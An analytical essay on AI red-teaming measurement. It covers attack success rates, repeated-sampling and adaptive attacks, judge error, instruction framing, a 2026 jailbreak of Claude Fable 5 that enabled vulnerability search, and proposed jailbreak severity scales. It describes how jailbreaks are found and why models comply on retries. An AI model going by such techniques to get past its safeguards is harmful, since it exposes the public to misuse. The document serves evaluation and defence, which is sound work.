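The largest direct comparison seems to favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. Only 1.97% of individual attempts at a puzzle succeeded.

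But the users chose their own methods, and those who wrote programs to attack the chatbot were probably more skilled and determined than those who typed a few messages and left. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions, since they began by labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. A user who lost interest after three messages therefore counts as a failed manual attacker.

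Some of the bias works against automation. As Mulla and colleagues point out, few people bother to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation gets more of the hard cases. It still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although only a handful of people used it on many of them. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work, and these mixed cases succeeded less often than the purely automated ones (63.1% against 76.9%). People often change methods when their first one has failed, so this gap doesn't mean that human help was harmful. The study shows that people who automate solve more puzzles, but Dreadnode would have had to assign the methods at random to learn how much a given tester would gain by switching.

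FAR.AI comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its expert and its random search used the same blocks on the same models. Across the ten combinations of domain and breakable model, the success rates of the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, and found no new kinds of weak point. This is plausible, but the design made this result likely, because the expert could not add a new block and had to spread the candidates evenly over the main types of attack. An average for each domain also shows only that both approaches did well in the same domains, not that they exploited the same flaw. One expert working under these rules is too little evidence to conclude that human attackers have nothing new to contribute.

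When Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack's ability to adapt mattered far more than whether a person or a program ran it. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but automated attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who beat every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks beat none.

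Nasr and colleagues still considered people the best source of attacks tailored to a defence, but GPT-Red has since outperformed people on at least some tasks. SiliconANGLE reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The human figure seems low given that people beat every defence in one competition, but that competition had 500 participants and needed only one of them to succeed. A small team on a deadline may do much worse. Where the goal is clear and a program can check the result, a model trained to attack can now outperform professional testers, though people still have to decide which goals are worth testing.

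FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because each one needs its own expensive search against a live model. It acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. Adding them would therefore matter most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no jailbreaks on the leaderboard.

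## Can two red-teaming results be compared, and how serious is a successful attack?

If one model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and another has 20%, the first may be safer, or it may have faced an easier test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers often compare rates from mismatched tests, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Two rates can show which model is safer only if both tests aim to measure the same quantity, with the same sort of harmful goals, number of attempts and definition of success. Each test must also measure that quantity accurately, which depends on its prompts and its judge.

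### Attempts, goals and judges

The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the attack method does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older one drew a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

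The researchers also sent the smallest Llama 2 chat model a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies unusually varied. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best method scored 88% on that model and many others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so a gap of five points means little, but many of the jailbreak methods apparently did worse than repeating the plain request.

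Repetition works on current models as well as on older ones like Llama 2. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents on 735 requests they should have refused. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技), reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but over five runs they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If its five runs had been independent, the 68.3% would have been about 95%, so a tester who wants a five-attempt rate has to run all five attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

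Success rates also depend on which requests a test includes. Arena's models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of requests for cyberattacks, so the same models would look worse on a test with more fraud requests. Some test sets include requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asks how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of its ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The set's creators had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses.

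Errors by the judge can create a difference between two models that are equally easy to break. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, α is 50% for both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the ASR comes out at 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the first model, against 76% and 16% on the second. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The researchers recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack method, which FAR.AI could do only in part, since its sample contained no successful attacks on the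 strongest models.

Test results are harder to judge when the model is an agent. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model in Arena's test eventually refused but had already taken some action. A test based only on the final answer would count these cases as refusals.

The same test of the same model may give a different result a month later. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk, measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. When SecureBio ran it repeatedly in October and early November 2026, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes such changes as missing from model cards, the reports that developers publish at launch. The developer may have adjusted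 its filters, or the model's replies may vary from run to run, so a published rate should include the test date as well as the model's name.

### Three scoreboards

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), adding to the existing scoreboards from FAR.AI and Gray Swan. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which applies common adversarial techniques. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first.

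| Source | What the headline number measures | Safer if | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, for FAR.AI | Average dollars spent to find one universal jailbreak by random search | Higher | 4 |
| Gray Swan, misuse benchmarks | Chance that one attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon | Lower | 54 |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Higher | 56 |

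A model could rank differently on all three without any of them being wrong. One that refuses too much would lose points only on the Safety Index. One with a single rare but severe flaw might do well on Gray Swan's benchmark, yet FAR.AI's search could still find the flaw. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. That is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but the index therefore compares whole products with models alone. The index also omits bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

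FAR.AI and Gray Swan do agree in placing OpenAI ahead of Google. OpenAI's model beat Google's on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to break than Google's Gemini 4 Neon on both of Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks. But this is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because the models are from different generations. None of Gray Swan's five newest reports covers any of the four models FAR.AI tested.

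FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### What happens when only the instructions change

The instructions organisers give attackers also influence the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to hundreds of words. Some just asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

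The researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker model produced 100 attacks from each version, and each attack was sent to five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

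Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when their instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Explicit definitions of harm lowered the success rate, from 18.7% to 15.1%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger refusals. Medium-length instructions had the lowest success rate, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. Naming a specific harm could also make attacks less successful. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they named a particular weapon, presumably because the model has stronger safeguards against such requests.

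The researchers estimated how much a typical change in each of these influences shifts the odds of success. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the kind of harm an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

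This may be true only of models as similar as these five, which all have open weights and come from two families, Mistral and GLM. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the number of universal jailbreaks ranged from none to hundreds depending on the model. The findings on examples and definitions are also weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the original five texts. Judging by the overall rates, only about two of the five included examples, so the comparison is between a couple of organisations' instructions and the rest, which differ in many other ways.

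A single model judged all the replies, and no human attackers took part. The patterns did hold when Feffer and colleagues used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and then as a target, so they are probably not limited to small models. In any case, testers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them, because a red-teaming exercise may find few psychological harms simply because no one was told to look for them.

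### The Fable 5 dispute

Even a perfectly measured success rate counts a vague outline of an attack the same as a working program. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of the data company Scale AI, recommends scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. It reports that, on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced violations 44% of the time and the two best closed models under 1%. It also recommends having cyber experts decide whether what an agent built is dangerous. In June 2026, a disagreement over that question led to one of the world's most capable models being taken offline.

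Anthropic had launched the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that safeguards diverted queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model, citing national security concerns about the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

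The reported cause was a jailbreak, discovered by Amazon, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was "narrow" and gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models. Anthropic didn't dispute in that reply that the safeguards had failed, but the two sides disagreed about how much the failure mattered and had no agreed way to settle it.

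The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, and a letter from him reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and report malicious activity to the government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a filter Anthropic had added blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

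*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Measuring what a model can do gives officials something to judge a particular jailbreak against, but it doesn't settle how serious that jailbreak is.

In June, a technique for making Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities was enough to prompt an export order. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 announced that all users could now have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The same kind of output can therefore change from a breach to a permitted use within three months. This doesn't prove that the government overreacted, because the June technique may have gone further than the later permission does, and defenders had three more months to prepare.

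### How Anthropic would score a jailbreak

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks (Mitchell, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, 3 July 2026). It based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as a sign that AI developers had reached a conclusion the security industry came to years earlier. The companies helping to draft the scale included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which had reportedly found the disputed jailbreak.

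An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The assessor adds up the scores to reach one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.)

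Assessors may raise that result, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding once it has the scores, though it can still score leniently. The score for capability gain matters especially, because a zero ends the assessment at CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

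Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output today would give attackers no added capability, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The reasoning is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's main argument in the Fable 5 dispute decisive. If other public models gave the same help, the jailbreak that led to the export order would score CJS-0. The rating also depends on what other companies have released. Once one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model is rated less severe, even if the first release was a mistake.

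A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score once it is public. This reflects the immediate risk accurately enough, but a developer can keep a rating low by keeping the report private, and the rating may be out of date as soon as somebody leaks the report.

Another public scale shows how much a severity score depends on the factors chosen. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of ten by the share of AI companies affected (weighted 25%), the share of models affected (15%), how many subjects it can be adapted to (30%) and how faithfully the model's output meets the request (30%). In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. The formula does not include whether the attacker could have found the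 same material elsewhere, so a jailbreak that made every model output a well-known scanner's results could score highly here and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

### The industry's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) turned the idea into a shared framework, whose four categories closely match those of the draft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, covered the framework on 10 November and also likened it to CVSS.

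| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | FMF version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How much does it unlock? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone use it? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

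The clearest changes are to the names and who backs the framework. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a "tiered assessment methodology" that combines the four scores. The announcement gives no point values and doesn't mention the rule in Anthropic's draft that a rating may go up but not down. That rule is worth keeping because it is the draft's main protection against a developer that would rather not have a serious fault on record.

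Both versions are open to the objection that developers are rating faults in their own products. The endorsements in the FMF's announcement all come from member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI). Anthropic invites outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, but reviews the reports itself. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That statement leaves open whether it had found any at the level below. To check, outsiders would need the scores and the reasons behind them.

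The companies compete with one another, so they won't always want to play down each other's problems, and Amazon reportedly revealed a fault in Anthropic's model. Developers also know things that outsiders often don't, such as how reliably a technique gets past the live safeguards. But neither point justifies letting a company make the final judgment about its own model, and a published scale at least lets someone else score the attack.

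It is not yet known whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans to test this, and also whether the scores match real differences in risk. Capability gain will probably be the hardest category to agree on, because assessors have to know what every other tool can do at the time. The FMF is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and intends to revise the framework afterwards.
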